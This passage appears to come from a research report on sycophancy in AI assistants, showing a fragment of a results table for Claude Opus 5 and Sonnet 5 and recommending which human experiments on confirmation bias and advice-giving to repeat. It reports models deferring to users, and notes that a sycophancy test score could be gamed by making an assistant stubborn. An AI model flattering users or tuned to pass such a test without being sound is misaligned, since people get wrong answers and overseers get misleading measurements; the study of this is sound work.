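| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

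Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic, but it ignored most suggestions from trustworthy sources. When Shapira and colleagues used system prompts that warned models only about deferring to users, the models deferred less to other sources too. A company could therefore improve its assistant's score on a sycophancy test by making the assistant stubborn. Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor but still deferred to users a great deal.

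### Which human experiments to repeat

The default condition of the rule-discovery experiment most needs repeating on current models. The 102-model test can't replace it, because that test measured arguments about decisions, not the choice of examples. Models also differ far more in how often they choose confirming examples than they seem to in the slant of their arguments. Researchers should repeat the condition with assistants from several companies and publish the triples each one chose, to show whether assistants that chose more confirming examples left more people with the wrong rule.

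Repeating Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison with no chat is less urgent, since current models' first replies have a similar slant. The benefit of chatting might be larger now if newer models give correct answers more often on tasks such as the tax calculation. Testing longer conversations would be more useful than testing more short ones, because assistants with similar first replies may respond differently to a user who keeps insisting.

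The debugging experiment and the *Science* study of personal conflicts did not include an ordinary assistant, so a replication that added a current one would be more informative than one that only repeated the original conditions. Relationship advice is a good place to start, because Anthropic found sycophancy there almost three times as often as in personal guidance overall.
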